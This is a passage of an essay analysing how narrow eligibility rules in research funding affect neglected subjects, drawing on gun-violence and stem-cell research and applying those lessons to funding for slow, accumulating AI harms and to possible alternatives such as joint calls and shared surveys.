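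The better measure depends on what would have happened without the rule. If gun research would have grown as fast as the rest of medicine, the country lost more than half of the papers it would otherwise have had by 2012, but if the number of papers would have stayed flat anyway, the country lost none.

Lott's better argument is that federal grants paid for very little of this research in the first place. Only 3.2% of the firearms papers published from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged federal money. The figure was 2.9% even for papers from before 2000, many of which would have been funded before the rule. But counting papers gives a quick analysis of existing figures the same weight as a ten-year survey. Lott says that most of this research uses data already collected by agencies such as the FBI and the CDC. The rule may have done more damage to those data than to the number of papers. *Information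 Needs and Data Harmonization* blames the long gap in funding for data so fragmented that they suit only narrow studies. For anyone tracking an accumulating harm, the lack of better data could matter more than a fall in the number of papers.

Another federal funder, the Justice Department's National Institute of Justice, continued to pay for gun research throughout, but it focused on different questions. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, found that 57% of the studies funded by health agencies covered suicide, compared with 7% of those funded by the institute. Suicides make up more than half of American gun deaths. When one funder leaves a subject, most of the research on the largest part of that subject can therefore be lost even if another funder stays.

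Federal money returned gradually, so its return is a poor test of what happens when a rule ends. NIH first used the word "firearm" in a funding call in 2013, according to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*. By Lott's count, federal spending then rose from $1.9 million a year in 2011–2014 to $10.8 million a year in 2015–2018. Congress began setting aside $25 million a year for the CDC and NIH in 2020, and Lin and colleagues' figures for five agencies total about $53.7 million a year for 2020–2022. The new money can't have started a recovery that began in 2011, although it may have paid for larger studies. The $25 million is also not secure. House Republicans proposed cutting it to zero in 2025, according to Giffords' *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025), a statement from another campaign group. Congress kept the money, but a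 team planning a ten-year study would have to expect several more such votes.

### Stem cells after 2001

In August 2001, President George W. Bush set conditions on federal funding for research with human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal grants to study lines of cells that already existed, but not to create or study new ones. They could still use private or state money for either purpose. The policy was generous in one sense, because the government had never paid for such research, but scientists had expected more. Contamination from mouse cells also made most of the approved lines unsuitable for treating patients.

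Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by tracking later papers that cited 16 important early papers on these cells. They reasoned that almost anyone who built on this work would cite at least one of the 16. For comparison, they did the same with papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. The breakthroughs in both fields came from American laboratories in 1998, and scientists can't easily switch from one field to the other.

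Invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose that before the rule, American and foreign scientists each published 100 papers a year in both fields. A few years later, foreign scientists publish 300 in each field, while Americans publish 240 on RNA interference and 120 on stem cells. American output relative to what we would expect is then

$$\frac{120/300}{240/300} = \frac{0.4}{0.8} = 0.5.$$

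American stem-cell research has grown by 20%, yet it is only half as large as the other field would lead us to expect.

By the real version of this measure, American research was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–2003 and 29% below in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable.

Other American institutions recovered only in part, but the 25 leading universities caught up almost completely. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001, so working with colleagues abroad may have been another way around the rule. Scientists who used both federal and private money had to keep the work funded by each in separate laboratories. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, a research centre in California, said in The Scientist's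 *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that the work had become time-consuming and that he was limiting his "effort in this field".

Other researchers had already found a decline by a different method. Owen-Smith and McCormick counted stem-cell papers by keyword, and the American share of theirs also fell from 2001. The cause and size of the decline are less certain, for several reasons:

- The drop in 2001 came too early for the policy to explain most of it, since Bush announced the policy in August and papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged research, and they can't fully separate the two effects.
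- Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for stem-cell research. That would widen the gap even if American scientists had changed nothing.
- When Furman and colleagues used other stem-cell research as the comparison, the gap was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because laboratories could switch from embryonic cells to other kinds. But switching would have made the gap look larger, so part of the decline may have affected American stem-cell research in general.

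### The price of a new topic

Rules can also draw researchers towards a subject. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied NIH calls for research on particular topics to estimate how much money it took to get scientists to change direction. An early version of the study, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a one-standard-deviation change, which it described as small, required an extra $1 million a year. This was a fourfold increase in funds, which implies a rise from about $330,000 to about $1.3 million. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), also concludes that switching is expensive, but finds that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

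Scientists were much more likely to respond to a funding call close to their current work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*. If AI researchers behave the same way, few will leave a subject just because one funder stops paying for it, and few will take up slow harms just because a funder drops a narrow eligibility rule. It would be cheaper to persuade someone who already follows teenagers' use of social media to study chatbots as well than to persuade someone who studies the inner workings of models to take up that work.

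Myers's estimates of what it costs to get scientists to change topic probably don't apply to AI. A biologist who changes topic may need new animals, equipment and staff, while a psychologist may need only a new questionnaire. The estimates also come from people who already had a line of research to leave, and a doctoral student choosing a first topic has much less to give up.

The length of a grant can matter as well as its topic. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics how hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, while both longer and larger grants made respondents less concerned with speed. Because the grants were hypothetical, this is weaker evidence than Myers's study of actual calls. Still, the results suggest that longer grants alone may not overcome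 the career pressures against long studies.

### Proposals that fall between fields

A subject can also struggle to win funding when no rule excludes it. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to an Australian government scheme that covers every discipline. They scored each proposal by how evenly it was spread across fields and how far apart those fields were. Proposals with higher scores were less likely to win funding, even after the researchers allowed for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution.

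Bromham and colleagues could measure success rates because their data include rejected proposals. Almost nobody can do this for AI grants. They couldn't tell whether reviewers were unfair to proposals that crossed fields or whether those proposals were weaker on average. Some such proposals will deserve rejection, because it is hard to write a plan that satisfies both an economist and a neuroscientist.

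The finding is relevant to intermediate harms only when a study crosses disciplines as well as cause areas. The invented election study does, because it combines psychological tests with a model of voting. The fraud study could stay within criminology and avoid this disadvantage.

### Donors who keep giving

Philanthropic donors tend to fund the same recipients year after year. Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022), in *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, used American tax forms from 2010 to 2019 to trace 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to and from organisations involved in science and higher education. When a donor gave to a recipient in one year, it gave again the next year 69% of the time, compared with 8% in a random network. After seven years of continuous giving, this rose to nearly 90%. The amount usually stayed about the same.

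Repeat funding may slow the effect of any change in a funder's rules. If 69 of a foundation's 100 recipients return each year, only 31 places are open to new recipients in the first year after a change, and the longest-standing recipients will be the hardest to displace. Two donors that shared one recipient were also 135 times as likely as a random pair to share another, so similar donors may overlook the same groups.

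In these figures, a three-year grant paid in yearly instalments could look like three separate decisions to give. The recipient is often a whole university, so a donor could give to Harvard every year while moving its money from one laboratory to another. Relationships that last seven years probably suited both sides from the start, so the 90% doesn't show that time itself makes donors loyal. Shekhtman and colleagues found a similar pattern in grants for research alone, with 64% repeating the next year.

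### What carries over to AI

AI is more like stem cells than gun injuries in that researchers excluded by one large funder can look for money elsewhere. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a restriction most when their field is exciting, other funding is available and they disagree with the restriction. Research on slow AI harms only partly meets these conditions. The field is exciting, and the GTR AI Safety Fund and a few others might accept the chatbot study. But many safety researchers may agree with their funders that catastrophe should come first, and so not try to work around the rule. Donors also had a clear reason to pay for stem cell research, which promised treatments for diseases such as diabetes, while research on declining judgement offers no comparable product.

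Company laboratories may help less with research on AI harms than they did with stem cells. Geron, a biotechnology company, helped fund the work that first isolated human embryonic stem cells, and it kept funding stem cell research after 2001. Geron could profit from the results, whereas an AI company has little to gain from finding that its chatbot makes people dependent.

Most limits in AI funding are priorities rather than bans, so they should have less effect than the Dickey Amendment did. Congress cut the CDC's funding when it imposed the condition, and it controlled the agency's whole budget. A private funder that prefers research on catastrophic risk has no such power over a university. The National Science Foundation's cancellation of misinformation grants is closer to what Congress did. But the Dickey Amendment's wording covered only advocacy, and people still avoided the whole subject,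 so a preference could deter applicants too.

The biggest difference is that gun research had been growing for 12 years before Congress acted, while research on accumulating AI harms had barely begun when funders wrote their current rules. If a rule keeps a field from forming, publications won't fall, so comparing publication counts before and after won't show the rule's effect. OpenAI's 2025 call left out adults, so researchers could instead compare work on chatbot use by adults and by teenagers, which doesn't require an earlier trend.

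Growth in AI research would also revive the argument about counts and shares. If the number of AI papers doubles in two years while the number on slow harms rises by half, the share on slow harms will fall by a quarter. The share of papers on gun violence didn't start to fall until six years after the Dickey Amendment, so a study of the 2026 calls that stopped in 2028 could miss a similar decline.

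## Are narrow funding rules justified, and what are the alternatives?

Congress restricted gun research and President Bush restricted stem cell research because of political and moral objections. Funders of AI research, by contrast, mostly have practical reasons for narrow rules, and some of those reasons are good. But a rule can be the best choice for the funder that wrote it and still contribute to a gap in the field.

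### Why a funder might stay narrow

Judging proposals takes knowledge that few people have. Campos and Schiff point out in their chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that grantmakers in this field have to keep up with both the technology and the politics. People with advanced machine learning skills are hard to hire and keep, which limits how many kinds of project a funder can evaluate well. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers.

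Suppose a funder employs four reviewers, all experts on how models behave. If they receive the chatbot study, they can't easily tell whether its test of writing ability is any good. They could ask a psychologist, but they would have to find the right one and decide how far to trust the answer.

Clear limits also save applicants' time. If 1,000 teams each spend 40 hours on a proposal and 20 of them win, the other 980 have spent 39,200 hours on unsuccessful proposals. A rule that keeps 700 ineligible teams from applying saves 28,000 hours.

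A narrow aim makes a funder easier to hold to account. A fund for preventing catastrophe has to explain how each grant might help prevent one, whereas almost any grant could count as a success for a fund that aims to make AI good for society. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a grantmaker writes that unaligned superintelligence seems to be the default outcome and would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and so looks only for projects that might delay or avert it. Anyone who accepts both premises would struggle to justify a five-year study of chatbot users. Because the premises are stated, readers who reject them can see exactly where they disagree with the grantmaker.

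Campos and Schiff describe a weakness in this argument. Catastrophes are rare by definition, so funders get little evidence about whether their strategy works. Donors can check whether a fund stayed on its subject, but they can't easily tell whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

The best argument for narrow rules may be that they can create a field. Early donors to AI safety had to pick people without the usual signs of credibility, because the subject had no university programmes or credentials. A broad science funder would probably have rejected these people's proposals when comparing them with ordinary computer science. But research on slow AI harms is now in a similar position, so the same argument supports a narrow fund for it.

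### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Many funders influenced by effective altruism choose causes by three standards. Importance is the amount of good that solving the problem would do, tractability is how much of it extra work would solve, and neglectedness is how little money it already gets. Multiplied together, they give the good done by an extra dollar:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}} \times \frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more funding}} \times \frac{\%\text{ more funding}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

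The three fractions are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order.

The result for an intermediate harm depends heavily on whether the funder counts its later growth. In year 4, the accumulating harm from the earlier example has reached 37.1 units and is heading for 200, while a steady present harm stays at 100. Suppose the accumulating harm gets $2 million a year and the steady one gets $4 million, and that 1% more funding solves 0.1% of either problem. An extra $1 million then solves 5% of the accumulating harm or 2.5% of the steady one.

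| What the funder counts | Size of the problem | Removed by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Steady harm | 100 units | 2.5 units |
| Accumulating harm as it stands in year 4 | 37.1 units | 1.9 units |
| Accumulating harm with a 20% chance of reaching its limit | 69.7 units | 3.5 units |
| Accumulating harm if it is certain to reach its limit | 200 units | 10 units |

The accumulating harm is the better choice if the funder gives it more than about an 8% chance of reaching its limit, assuming that it otherwise stays where it is. A 1 in 1,000 chance that it causes a catastrophe of 1 million units would add 1,000 units to the expected size of the problem, far more than everything else in the table. The decision would then depend almost entirely on whether the funder believes Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

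Funders of work on present harms have a fair reason to ignore how much those harms might grow. Nearly every harm could grow, so considering potential growth may reward whichever applicant tells the most alarming story. But ignoring it completely amounts to assuming that harms won't grow at all, which is also hard to defend.

How neglected a topic looks depends on where the funder draws the boundary around it. Research on chatbot dependence looks neglected on its own, but less so as part of "AI and society". Funders on each side of a boundary may also assume that those on the other side already fund the topic.

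Tractability is the hardest to estimate, because the first few million dollars would mostly buy measurements and might not reduce the harm. Some funders allow for this. *Our grantmaking process*, a fund's account of how it chooses grants, lists the value of information as one consideration, and the fund accepts projects that would be valuable enough if they succeeded, even if they will probably fail. The chatbot study could rate well on value of information, since other funders could use even a finding of no effect to decide where not to spend.

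### Who would control a shared budget

A single budget for all AI harms would remove the boundary, but each side has reason to fear that the other would take the money. Bristow and colleagues describe and reject stereotypes in which one side thinks talk of extinction has been used to "hijack" the conversation, and the other compares work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They do find a real disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control, which also affects how each side thinks money should be divided.

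Each side's fear could come true even if everyone acted in good faith. A panel that ranks proposals by expected damage will favor research on a small chance of extinction over research on almost any present harm, while a panel that ranks them by strength of evidence will favor research on documented discrimination over almost any forecast. A study of an intermediate harm could come second under both systems and get no funding.

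The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows that money can be divided very differently from how organisers expect. According to Manifund, the fund had estimated that its Freedom Track would receive $2 million to $4 million, but it ended up with about $31 million. Donors chose how far to defer to each group of evaluators, so this isn't evidence of capture. But a foundation that had joined because it liked the forecast would not have got the division it expected.

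Guaranteeing each area a minimum would reduce the fear that one will crowd out the other. A $10 million fund could reserve $3 million for present harms and $3 million for catastrophic risk, leaving $4 million open to either or to subjects in between. The organisers would still have to agree on who judges applications for the open $4 million.

### Sensible boundaries with a gap between them

The case against narrow rules is that they can leave a study without a funder even when each funder has a reasonable basis for declining it. One funder might decline a study of how chatbots affect writing ability because the future effects are speculative, another because the link to catastrophe is indirect, and a third because writing ability isn't a health outcome.

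Even funders who want to fill gaps limit what they will consider. Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders for critical problems "that no one owns", but according to Manifund, it filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A problem that might slowly become catastrophic could remain unowned if it is judged unrelated.

A gap can also appear when several funders like the same project. *The commons without the tragedy*, by the founders of the grant platform Lightcone Commons, observes that every nonprofit funder wants to pay last, because if others pay first, it has more money for the things only it cares about. Suppose the chatbot study costs $1 million and three funders each value it at $400,000. Together they value it at $1.2 million, but none will pay for it alone.

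Defenders of narrow rules can argue that this area is unfunded because little in it is worth funding, and that if a dozen funders pass over a subject, they may be right. This argument would be more convincing if all the funders had examined the subject and didn't share so many donors and advisers.

They can also say that good proposals are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that its staff had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects they found that were ready to start. The funder wanted to support this subject, so good proposals can be scarce even when no rule discourages them. Scarcity also doesn't imply that the missing work has little value. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff describe critical gaps for which they have received no good applications.

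Funders could tell these explanations apart in two stages. First, they could run a round with no topic requirement and have reviewers score each proposal's quality. If several strong proposals on slow harms arrived, the old rules had probably been keeping them away. If few did, the funders could pay ten teams in neighbouring fields $50,000 each to plan a study. Good plans would show that capable people existed but hadn't been looking for this money. If even paid teams couldn't design a workable study, the subject would look intractable for now.

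The second stage matters because an open call shows a funder only what people are ready to propose. If no one proposes work on a topic, a funder that relies on open calls can go years without learning why. The EA Forum post *What's wrong with grantmaking* calls evaluating incoming proposals "passive grantmaking" and contrasts it with helping to create projects.

Low value is the hardest explanation to confirm, because a short pilot can easily miss a harm that builds up over decades. Funders would do better to agree on how large an effect must be to matter, then choose a study long enough to detect an effect of that size.

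### Lessons from other movements

Research on other movements offers more evidence about tactics and alliances than about shared budgets. Campos and Schiff describe the animal welfare campaigner Henry Spira, who publicly threatened companies' reputations while negotiating privately with their staff. They also discuss the radical flank effect, in which radical activists make opponents more or less willing to deal with moderates. Researchers disagree about how often it helps.

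If one group's militancy does help another, separate funding has an advantage. The civil rights research described earlier suggests that radicals' militancy increased donations to moderates. A joint fund that wanted to keep all its donors happy might have dropped the radicals, which would have weakened both groups. The comparison with AI is loose because research such as a study of chatbot users doesn't pressure anyone, but campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophic harms could still benefit from separate funding.

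Campos and Schiff also list conditions that help coalitions form, including social ties, shared ideas, political opportunities and money to spend on cooperation. Donors and organisations concerned with extreme AI risk have many of these advantages and have used them to build close relations with AI companies. But they have largely failed to form coalitions with AI ethics groups, whose aims seem closer to theirs than the companies' aims do.

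Campos and Schiff trace part of the hostility to disputes over recognition. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over concerns about AI safety, some people in AI ethics criticised him for not reacting similarly when Google pushed out the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru two years earlier. A joint budget wouldn't settle this grievance, and the two sides might argue about it at funding meetings. According to Bristow and colleagues, the camps already support many of the same policies, so a single project with a clear purpose may be a better start than a merger.

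The chapter's clearest lesson about money is that depending on a few donors is dangerous, which became obvious when Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto exchange founder and major donor, fell into scandal. Merging funds would increase that danger if one donor supplied most of the money.

### What each alternative would fix

The alternatives address different failures, and several could run together.

| Alternative | Failure it could repair | Main cost |
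|---|---|---|
| Judging every application in several tracks | A good proposal goes to the wrong reviewers | More reviewing and more disputes |
| Joint call | A subject spans several funders' interests | Funders must agree on the limits |
| Shared platform for splitting costs | Each funder waits for another to pay | Fees, and dependence on shared evaluators |
| Referral | A proposal reaches the wrong funder | Staff time, with no promise of money |
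| General support | Restricted grants keep an organisation from following a new question | Less control for the donor |
| Call reserved for intermediate harms | No funder has a clear place for the subject | A new boundary, and possibly weak proposals |
| Long-term measurement paid for in common | Grants end before slow changes become visible | A commitment lasting decades |

More viewpoints may produce better decisions, but running multiple tracks takes more evaluator time, and someone has to settle the disagreements. If three evaluators on each of three tracks spend an hour on each of 300 applications, they need 2,700 hours, compared with 900 if each application goes to one track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has shown that projects can win money from several tracks at once. Its 2026 round also led to confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, though Manifund doesn't report that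 the tracks caused either. The fund asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, then had to clarify that the panel had no veto.

The 2026 multi-agent safety call is a good example of funders noticing a subject that fell between existing ones. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, making individual models safe is not enough when agents belonging to different people interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced that five organisations had joined the call, which offered up to $10 million in total. Teams could request up to $1 million over one or two years.

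Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners by 1 November, so nobody can yet judge the research. The call also had its own long list of exclusions. When funders pool their budgets, the joint call can end up narrower than any of their separate programmes if each partner insists on its own limits.

A smaller partnership may be easier to manage. Two funders offered about $10 million through Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. They expected the first application to take under an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks. Humanity AI also brings ten foundations together for its work on AI's social effects. But none of these three calls joins Humanity AI's foundations with the main catastrophic-risk funders. The calls are evidence that funders with similar interests can cooperate,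 but they don't show whether these two groups can.

When two funders on Lightcone Commons want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $6 million and the other $2 million, a $400,000 project costs them $300,000 and $100,000. Funders pay a 5% fee and can see the applications and most evaluations before committing anything. Applicants submit one flexible request instead of reframing their project for each funder, which would help a team keep both halves of a study together.

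The platform can't create interest in slow harms, though, because each donor still funds what they value most. Its evaluators come largely from the AI safety community and include Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The platform would test the idea better if some evaluators knew how to run long studies of people and some donors cared about present harms.

The evidence on referrals is disputed, and a referral helps little if the second funder has no money for the subject. Coefficient went further than a referral in September 2026, when it transferred its career transition programme to BlueDot Impact with a grant to support it. A catastrophic-risk funder could likewise send the proposals it receives on slow harms to the GTR AI Safety Fund and pay part of the cost. GTR already covers AI's gradual effects on people and invites other funders to join it.

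General support suits an organisation that already has a good idea and competent staff. It is a poor way to start research on a new subject, because the recipient may spend the money on its existing work. Public records rarely show how recipients use the money, so there is little evidence either way. Funders could collect better evidence with little effort by asking recipients for a one-page account of any new questions the money allowed them to study.

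A reserved call would be a more direct solution. It could require applicants to describe a harm that is tolerable now and explain how it might grow, without requiring proof that it will. The GTR fund is the closest existing example, but it is too new to show results. Reviewers would be tempted to fund weak proposals just to spend the budget, so the call should let them leave money unspent. It should also run for several rounds, since people who have never had a reason to work on the subject may need a year or two to form a team.

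Common measurement seems the most valuable of these options for accumulating harms, because both camps could use the results without agreeing about catastrophe. For example, a survey that tested 5,000 people a year at $50 each would cost $250,000 a year before staff costs, or $50,000 for each of five funders. It could track people's ability to check claims, their dependence on chatbots and their trust in public institutions, while each funder paid separately for research on the trend that worried it most. Economists already use employment statistics this way, which is evidence that a shared record is valuable but doesn't show that foundations could maintain one.

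The risk is that a funder leaves. Campos and Schiff note that donors are reluctant to make long-term commitments because AI changes quickly and a breakthrough can make a research direction obsolete. A survey of lasting abilities would face less of this risk than a survey about particular chatbots.

### How to spend much larger sums

Grantmakers spent late 2026 preparing for far more money. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. Pollard also cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring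 2027, and nobody knows how much of their money will go to research on AI.

Finding enough grantmakers may be harder than finding money. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that discloses Coefficient as its main funder, warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that the new funds might take years to spend. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has about 75 staff, including a share of its support staff, to direct $1 billion this year. If a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, funders would need about 280 people to spend it at the same rate.

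Staff shortages make narrow filters more attractive, but more funding weakens the case for them. In the earlier example, suppose funding for the steady harm rises from $4 million to $16 million a year. An extra $1 million would then remove only 0.6 units of the steady harm, compared with 1.9 units of the accumulating harm, so the accumulating harm would be the better choice even for a funder who ignored future growth. As popular subjects receive more funding, the neglected subjects between them should look better by funders' own standards.

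One proposal is for funders to hire more people to seek out projects. The Coefficient staff who describe critical gaps say this has worked well so far but takes far more staff time per dollar granted than reading applications, and they closed a call for proposals to free up that time. If other funders do the same, what gets funded will depend less on written eligibility rules and more on the interests of a few dozen staff. Those staff can fill gaps that no applicant noticed, but closing calls leaves people with unfamiliar ideas fewer places to apply.

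Another approach is to create more funds. In September, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for "Launchpad Funds" in global health and wellbeing, offering each fund from $200,000 to more than $50 million. It hopes each will eventually attract and spend at least $100 million from other donors. A new fund could bring in specialists whom existing funders lack. However, Coefficient wants each fund to have clearly defined goals, so more funds could mean more narrow rules.

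Donors could also let other people decide what to fund. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, Forethought, 2026) discusses challenges beyond an AI takeover and why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving. If donors delegate to the same few advisers, though, the list of subjects may barely change. Regranting, in which individuals get a budget to award as they see fit, would spread the decisions more widely. A regrantor who liked the chatbot study could fund a pilot within days.

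But making grants quickly has its own dangers. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worries about a return to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022, when Bankman-Fried's Future Fund was giving money away. Young sets aside the fraud at Bankman-Fried's exchange and asks which grants did harm and how Lightcone Commons could do better. With a written rule, outsiders can at least check a funder's decisions against it.

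The money may also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said they would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could hit most of the field's donors at once.

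Annual contributions to a shared survey would be vulnerable to such a crash, but an endowment invested outside AI would be safer. An endowment of $6.25 million, less than 0.01% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged, would pay the survey's $250,000 annual cost indefinitely if it returned 4% a year after inflation.
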